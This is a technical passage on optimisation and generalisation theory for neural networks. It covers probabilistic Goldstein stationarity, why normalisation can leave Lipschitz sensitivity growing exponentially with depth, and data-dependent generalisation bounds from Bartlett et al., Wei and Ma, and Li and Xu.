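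The paper proposes probabilistic Goldstein stationarity as a first step towards a more tractable target. Goldstein's condition fails if there is even one direction along which all the gradients within distance δ have a component greater than ε. The probabilistic version allows all these gradients to have a component of at least τ along some directions, provided these make up at most a fraction ρ of random directions.

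The algorithm for finding such points needs only values of the loss. It tries many random steps of length δ, takes the best one if it lowers the loss by at least τδ, and otherwise stops. If the loss starts Δ above its lower bound, the algorithm can take at most Δ/(τδ) successful steps, whatever Λ is. With Δ = 2, δ = 0.1, τ = ρ = 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it needs at most about 2.4 million evaluations of the loss.

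The drawback is that the condition is much weaker in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. Suppose the gradient is constant near some point and the network has a million weights. The gradient's component along a typical random direction is then only about a thousandth of its norm. With τ = ρ = 0.01, the point counts as stationary even if the gradient has norm 4. Dividing τ by the square root of the number of weights would fix this, but it would multiply the number of evaluations by about the same factor.

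### How exponential smoothing and exponential growth fit together

Exponential sensitivity is compatible with Than's 2025 theorem, according to which normalisation smooths a network exponentially, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on sensitivity. The bound is the product of s/σ over the layers, where s is the largest singular value of a layer's matrix and σ is the standard deviation. In the opening illustration, s is 1 in every layer, and the length before rescaling, which plays the role of σ, is 1/2 at the sensitive input. The bound there is therefore 2³⁰, which is exactly the network's sensitivity.

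Multiplying every matrix in the illustration by ten does not change the network's outputs, because normalisation cancels the factor. The network's Lipschitz constant is still 2³⁰, whereas without normalisation it would be 10³⁰. Normalisation therefore reduces the constant by a factor of about 10²¹, but the constant still grows exponentially with depth.

The two papers therefore compare normalised networks with different baselines. Than considers weights that have grown large, which can make the unnormalised network far more sensitive than the normalised one. Soleymani and colleagues limit every weight matrix to norm 1. An unnormalised linear network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so any exponential growth in sensitivity must come from the normalisation.

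Than's product can't shrink with depth, at least in layers of equal width with gains of 1 and no biases, even if correlated inputs raise the variance of some features. In these layers, the features entering a weight matrix have a mean square of at most 1, so its outputs have an average mean square of at most s². At least one output therefore has a standard deviation of at most s, which makes the factor s/σ at least 1, apart from the effect of the stabiliser. The same limit applies to layer normalisation for each example.

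### Replacing weight norms with measurements

Another way to avoid worst-case constants is to measure how sensitive the trained network is on its own data. This approach comes from generalisation theory, which bounds how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples.

An influential bound from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, uses a classifier's margin, which is its output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. For a network whose nonlinearities have Lipschitz constant 1, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a small sampling term and a term proportional to R/γ. The spectral complexity R is

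R = s₁ × … × s_D × ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_D/s_D)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where sᵢ is again the largest singular value of the i-th weight matrix and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of its rows. (The full version measures bᵢ from a fixed reference matrix, such as the identity for residual networks.)

Bartlett and colleagues compared the product of singular values with the gap between test and training error in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with normalisation and all other regularisation switched off. On CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels, the product tracked the gap closely. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. This made the bound useful for comparing networks, although the product still makes it grow exponentially with depth when the singular values exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*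 (2026) notes that the classic norm-based bounds all scale with at least this product.

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, replaced the product with norms that they measured on the training examples. The leading term of their bound is a sum over layers,

(‖h₁‖‖J₁‖ + … + ‖h_D‖‖J_D‖)/γ,

where hᵢ is the output of layer i and Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to hᵢ. It resembles the layer-by-layer formula for the gradient, which also multiplies an activation norm by a measure of later layers' sensitivity. Normalisation bounds ‖hᵢ‖ but not ‖Jᵢ‖.

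Measuring norms on the training set complicates the proof, because standard tools require a set of candidate networks chosen before seeing the data. Wei and Ma solve this by changing the loss. They start with a loss between 0 and 1 and set a threshold for each activation and Jacobian norm. When all norms are below their thresholds, the new loss equals the original. As a norm rises from its threshold to twice that value, the new loss rises to 1 and then stays there. The new loss is never lower than the original, so an upper bound on it also bounds the original.

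Wei and Ma limit the Jacobian between every pair of layers. Limiting only the Jacobians of the final output would not be enough, because these can change quickly from one input to the next. The new loss then has a Lipschitz constant polynomial in the thresholds, even for inputs on which the original network is exponentially sensitive.

A bound that is polynomial in depth can still be too large to be useful. The simplified theorem contains the term r³σ²t/√n, where r is the number of weight matrices, n the number of examples, σ the largest Jacobian norm and t the largest activation norm. With 50 layers, 50,000 examples and σ = t = 1, this term is about 560, before any factors for the weights. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. The full theorem is tighter, but it requires smooth nonlinearities and a network that classifies every training example correctly.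 A version for ReLU also requires the inputs to every ReLU to stay away from zero on the training data, because the derivative of ReLU jumps at zero.

### What the measurements show

Wei and Ma computed a version of the sum over three blocks of a 16-layer wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and plotted its 100 largest values on the training set. The values were far larger without batch normalisation than with it. In this network, normalisation was associated with a smaller product of activation and Jacobian norms, even though it directly controls only the activations.

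Wei and Ma also compared their sum with the product of singular values in networks with 10, 16, 22 and 28 layers. They merged each batch normalisation into the neighbouring weight matrix, as one can after training. Their sum was much lower than the product and appeared to scale well with depth. They trained one network per depth. The theorem as stated doesn't cover residual connections, though they say a slight modification would.

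Since normalisation already controls the activations, they tried adding a Jacobian penalty to the training loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in per cent, each from a single run.

| Setting | Normalisation | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Batch | 4.43 | not reported |
| Small step size | Batch | 5.98 | 5.46 |
| No data augmentation | Batch | 10.44 | 8.25 |
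| No batch normalisation | Layer | 6.20 | 5.57 |
| No batch normalisation | None | 6.65 | not reported |

The penalty helped in all three settings where they tried it, although two of these were deliberately handicapped versions of the standard setup.

A follow-up, *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019), builds the measurement into the margin. Its all-layer margin depends on how much one has to perturb all the layers at once to make the network misclassify an example. The resulting bound adds the layers' complexities instead of multiplying their Lipschitz constants.

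### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Than also proved a generalisation bound that uses local sensitivity. It divides the input space into regions and uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss within each region that contains training examples, so a network that is extremely sensitive elsewhere can still have a good bound. But the constant has to hold throughout a region, including at unseen inputs, so measuring it at the training examples isn't enough. When applying the bound to normalised networks, Than replaces the local constants with the product of s/σ over all layers, so the bound again depends on worst-case sensitivity.

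Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid products of norms by counting directions. For each layer of a fully connected network, they compute the effective dimension of its input features, which is roughly the number of directions that the features occupy across the dataset. In simplified form, and apart from constants and logarithms, the gap between test and training loss is at most the square root of

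(1/n) × the sum over layers of (input width + output width) × effective dimension.

With 20 layers of width 512 and 50,000 examples, this gives 14.5 if the features fill all 512 directions and 0.64 if each layer's effective dimension is 1. Useful values therefore require strong compression. Li and Xu found such compression in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, where most layers had an effective rank close to zero, and larger models often had lower bounds.

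Low-rank features therefore make this bound small, while in Soleymani and colleagues' construction the sensitive batch is nearly rank-deficient. The two results are compatible because the generalisation bound concerns inputs drawn from the training distribution, and a worst-case change may move inputs outside the directions that such data occupy.

The simplified bound also can't yet be fully measured, because the version that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions depends partly on the features of unseen data. Computing it from the training set alone requires assuming that the training features reveal the directions that matter in the whole population. Li and Xu leave open when ordinary properties of the features guarantee this.
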